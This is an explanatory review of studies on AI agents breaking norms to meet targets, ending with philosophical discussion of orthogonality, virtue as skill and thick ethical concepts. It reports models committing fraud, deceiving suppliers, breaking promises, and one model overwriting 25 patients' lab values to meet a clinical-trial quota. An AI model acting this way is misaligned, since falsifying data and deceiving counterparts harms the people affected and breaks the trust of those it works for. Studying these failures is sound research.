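*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares four methods in a game where the agent can gain by killing harmless creatures or taking too much from the environment. Without restrictions, the agent killed a creature in 95% of episodes. All four methods could bring violations close to zero, and each then kept about 84% of the unrestricted return. Because all four lost about the same 16%, the loss seems to come from the task rather than the methods, just as any driver who obeys the law loses time at red lights.

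#### Language models with a target to meet

Current language models often break norms when doing so would help them meet a target. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios adapted from American court cases. In each, the model had an opportunity to mislead someone but no instruction to do so. Without added pressure, the models responded fraudulently 3.0% of the time when advising a user, 14.7% when drafting a message and 21.4% when acting themselves. Prompts to maximise profit raised fraud rates, and a prompt to obey the law lowered them.

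*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave models tasks with a performance target and the means to cheat. In one, the model recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify, because the other 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5 and the limit is 10. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the 25 values as probable typing errors and overwrote them all.

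This task resembles medical advice more than driving, because a trial with falsified patients is a bad trial. The model met its target but did the job badly. Across 40 such scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt, the rate of misconduct ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. More capable models did not reliably behave better. Among nine pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer one misbehaved more often in four pairs and less often in five.

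Breaking the norm does not always bring success either. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents compete for karma, Reddit's measure of approval, by choosing content to post. The agents that chose the least harmful content finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. Yet the agents did not make safer choices in the round after a penalty. The result depends on the designers' choice of penalties, but it shows that misconduct can simply be incompetence.

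Results from a simulated vending business are less clear-cut. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and finished the year with an average of $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and finished with $9,235. In an earlier test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could be illegal but later moved towards similar arrangements.

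The same model can also be honest in one game and deceitful in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in one game and 61.9% in another. It also found that the rate of broken commitments did not by itself predict how much a group of identical agents earned. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that general-purpose models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises in full games of Diplomacy, with no clear link to model size. Those figures count promised actions that the models did not take, so some broken promises may be mistakes rather than betrayals.

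How much performance an agent loses by following a norm depends partly on the agent and partly on its surroundings. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) had a model sell a product with known flaws to a simulated buyer. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced its sales, but the steered model generally sold more than an unsteered one that was equally honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that marketplaces penalise the reputation of dishonest agents. A large enough penalty makes honesty part of selling well, so a designer can sometimes change the task when changing the learner is difficult.

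### Intelligence and goals in principle

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for a general form of the idea that ability and aims are independent. His *orthogonality thesis* holds, "with some caveats", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to reach goals, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One exception is that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

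The best argument for the thesis is that knowledge and planning can serve many ends. The same route planner can direct an ambulance to a hospital or a robber to a bank. Critics answer that a truly intelligent agent would see that some goals make no sense. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and many people would call this man irrational however well he plans. Defenders can reply that this uses a broader meaning of intelligence, and that a superb planner with a senseless goal would be just as dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

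Even if the thesis is true, it concerns which agents are *possible*. For nearly every level of intelligence $i$ and goal $g$, it claims that some agent could have both. A developer needs to know

$$P(g \mid i, D, M),$$

the probability that a system ends up with goal $g$ after training method $M$ has brought it to level $i$ on data $D$. This probability could be tiny for the goal the developer wants, although nothing rules that goal out. Knowledge of car repair is compatible with any attitude to robbery, yet GPT-4o began to recommend robbing banks after training on bad advice about cars. The planner and reward theorem has a similar limit, since it does not predict which goal a particular training run will produce.

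### Whether virtue is itself a skill

The separation between skill and values looks different if being good is itself a skill. *Ethical Expertise* (Stichter, 2007) credits the philosopher Julia Annas with reviving the ancient idea that virtues resemble practical skills. The idea is attractive mainly because it explains how people come to know what to do. An apprentice builder starts by copying others, then learns the reasons behind the work, and can eventually build a house unlike any they have seen. A person might learn honesty or courage in the same way.

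Annas thinks that virtue is like a skill, while Stichter thinks that it is one (Tanaka 2024, *On Virtues and Skills*). The strongest reason to think it is only like a skill is motivation, since we judge skill by what someone can do, and virtue also by what they choose to do. A potter who makes an ugly pot on purpose is still a good potter, but a person who lies on purpose does not show a mastery of honesty.

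Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, replies that motivation matters to skill too. Research on expertise shows that people need commitment to reach a high level and stay there, and we can also judge performers by how committed they are to the purpose of their skill. A surgeon who operates brilliantly but stops caring whether patients recover falls short as a surgeon. This reply works best for jobs whose purpose everyone accepts, and less well for the clinical trial, where the model showed great commitment to the target it was given.

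Both philosophers hold that virtue also requires practical wisdom, the judgement of how different aims fit into a good life, and neither considers this wisdom a skill. If either is right, a trusted set cannot consist of well-meaning but clumsy people. A learner needs to see honest advice that works, with enough variety and explanation to extend it to new cases, and a reason to use what it has learned. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter says that evidence is needed to determine whether people actually acquire virtue the way they acquire skills.

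### Understanding "cruel" without minding cruelty

A learner that keeps its teachers' knowledge but not their values also has to understand words that seem to express both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts *thin* terms such as "right" and "bad", which mainly evaluate, with *thick* ones such as "cruel", "kind" and "selfish", which seem to both describe and evaluate. "Fair" is often treated as thick too.

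In 1981 John McDowell argued against splitting a thick concept such as "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude. If "cruel" meant "causes suffering of type X" plus disapproval, an outsider could learn type X and apply the word correctly without seeing why anyone disapproves. But a beating, a joke and a silence can all be cruel, and they may have nothing in common except what a person who cares about suffering would notice. If so, an outsider would not know how to apply the word to a new case. Roberts (2011) examines this argument in *Shapelessness and the Thick* to clarify the view that thick concepts cannot be split at all.

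Bernard Williams partly agreed. He thought an observer of another culture has to grasp the point of its concepts from the inside, but can do so in imagination without adopting its values. An anthropologist may learn to predict exactly what a community will call blasphemous without believing in its gods.

Other critics defend the split itself. People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on new ones, so there has to be some pattern for them to pick up, even if nobody can put it into words. Blomberg (2007) defends *non-cognitivists*, who think moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts. In *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, Blomberg objects that McDowell's argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists have to believe. They might accept, for example, that nobody can give a neutral definition of cruelty, and still hold that calling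 something cruel expresses disapproval.

Language models offer some evidence on how much of this mastery is possible without the outlook. Mujtaba and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise violations, including unfairness, manipulation and deception, in games outside their training data. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy, although they have no goals. McDowell could answer that they depend on the outlook of the people who wrote the training text and the labels, who did care about such things. He could add that the remaining errors may be the cases where caring matters most.

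The agents that Li, Fung and colleagues tested are closer to Williams's anthropologist. When asked afterwards to judge their own runs, seven of the eleven models that had misbehaved recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical. This suggests that a model can apply ethical concepts well and still not act on them, although a judgement made afterwards does not prove that the model saw the problem while it was working. A developer therefore has to test a model's choices separately from its ability to apply ethical concepts.
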